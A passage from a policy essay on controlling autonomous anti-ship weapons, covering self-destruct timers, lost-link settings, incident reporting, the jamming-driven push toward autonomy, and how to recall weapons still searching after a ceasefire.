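Expiry devices are the most promising, partly because the same convention already regulates them on land. Its 1996 protocol on mines lets no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup device, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea, but its method would suit anti-ship drones with a much shorter time limit. If 50 drones outlived their mission, a 10 per cent failure rate would leave five armed. A rate of one in 1,000 would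 give a 95 per cent chance that none remained armed.

Testing timers is also much cheaper than testing target recognition. About 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and technicians could run them on a bench without firing a missile.

Lost-link defaults, which determine what a weapon does when it loses contact, are hard to declare honestly. A navy that announced that its weapons dive into the sea would be telling its opponent that jamming defeats them. Announcing that they start choosing their own targets would discourage jamming by making the consequences worse for everyone nearby. Both sides therefore have reasons to conceal the setting or lie about it, and a peacetime demonstration would not prove much.

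Incident reporting requires less trust. Under their 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and their navies met every year to discuss them. A similar arrangement could cover weapons that strike the wrong ship or leave their area. A navy could support its account with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the mission file before launch and deposited with a third party. If the navy later released the file, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. The fingerprint would not reveal what the seeker detected in its last seconds, and that record is destroyed when a missile out of contact explodes.

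### Jamming and the race to remove the operator

Communications denial may drive an arms race because each navy expects the other to jam its links and so builds weapons that can work without an operator. E-International Relations' *Introducing Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon* (2020) says states have a compelling reason to seek autonomy because a machine could respond as they want when communication and direct control are infeasible. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said a race towards greater autonomy was already well under way, in a joint statement quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*

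A navy that fears jamming has a motive to remove the operator even if its opponent has no autonomous weapons, which makes this race different from one in missile numbers. A mutual promise not to build such weapons would leave that motive in place, and a ban on jamming is very unlikely because jammers also protect ships from incoming missiles.

A simple calculation shows what better links could change. Compare a weapon that gives up when it loses contact with one that then selects a target itself. The second weapon's expected advantage is:

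**G = (1 − p) × (h × V − m × C)**

Here p is the chance that the link works when the operator needs it, h is the chance that the weapon hits a warship on its own, and V is the value of that hit. The chance of hitting the wrong ship is m, and C is the harm done by that mistake. If the second bracket equals 10 units, the advantage is 5 when the link works half the time and 1 when it works nine times in ten. A navy that puts the political drawbacks and development expense of autonomy at 2 units would choose it in the first case but not in the second.

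Resilient communication links reduce the pressure to make weapons autonomous but do not remove it. As long as a hit is worth more than the expected harm from mistakes, autonomous weapons still offer some advantage, which may look large to a navy that thinks it is losing. The war in Ukraine gives some support to the argument for resilient links, because the first responses to jamming there mostly left the choice of target to a person, though the distances were much shorter.

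Agreed limits could instead apply to the second bracket. If both navies accepted that autonomous weapons may attack only large warships away from shipping lanes, a strike on a ferry would do the attacker more diplomatic damage. Both would also benefit from complying, since merchant ships supply both sides and an autonomous weapon may misidentify its owner's vessels. But such limits hold only if each side believes the other is keeping them, and mission files are very hard to verify.

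The precedents for arms control are mixed. According to the same E-International Relations article, talks on outlawing bombing from aircraft failed in 1922–23 and again in 1932–34, as the interests of the major industrial countries prevailed. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them widely, but armies had plenty of other ways to fight. A navy that expects to lose its communications links will find autonomy harder to give up than armies found lasers.

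### Recall after a ceasefire

Weapons out of contact can also endanger a ceasefire. A commander may launch a weapon lawfully, and a ceasefire may then take effect while the weapon is still searching for a target and cannot be recalled. A strike an hour later could restart the war, particularly if the other side assumes that someone ordered it during the ceasefire.

The number of weapons armed at any moment depends on how often a navy launches them and how long they stay armed. If it launches ten an hour, each expires after six hours and none finds a target, 60 are armed at once. If they expire after 24 hours, 240 are. A 500-knot missile on a 300-mile flight poses a smaller problem because it arrives or crashes within about 36 minutes.

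Diplomats faced a similar problem when sailing ships spent months out of contact. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, allowed time for news of the peace to reach ships at sea. It required each side to return ships captured more than 12 days after ratification off much of the North American coast, and allowed up to 120 days in the most distant waters. A modern ceasefire could likewise take effect at sea only after the last weapon had expired. The parties would need to tell each other the longest expiry they had set, and they could also share the areas their weapons were searching so that ships could leave them.

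Recall by radio may be more practical than it appears. Even a weapon that keeps radio silence could carry a receiver for a stop order. Once a ceasefire begins, the fleet under attack also wants that order to get through, so it could switch off its jammers. It would then be trusting its opponent not to use the restored links to guide a last attack.

A weapon cannot receive an order to stop if the satellites or transmitters that would carry it have been destroyed, or if its designers left out a receiver because they assumed it would always be jammed. An uncrewed boat on a five-day silent voyage could remain a threat for days after a truce unless it checks for signals at set times and is programmed to disarm itself when it receives none.
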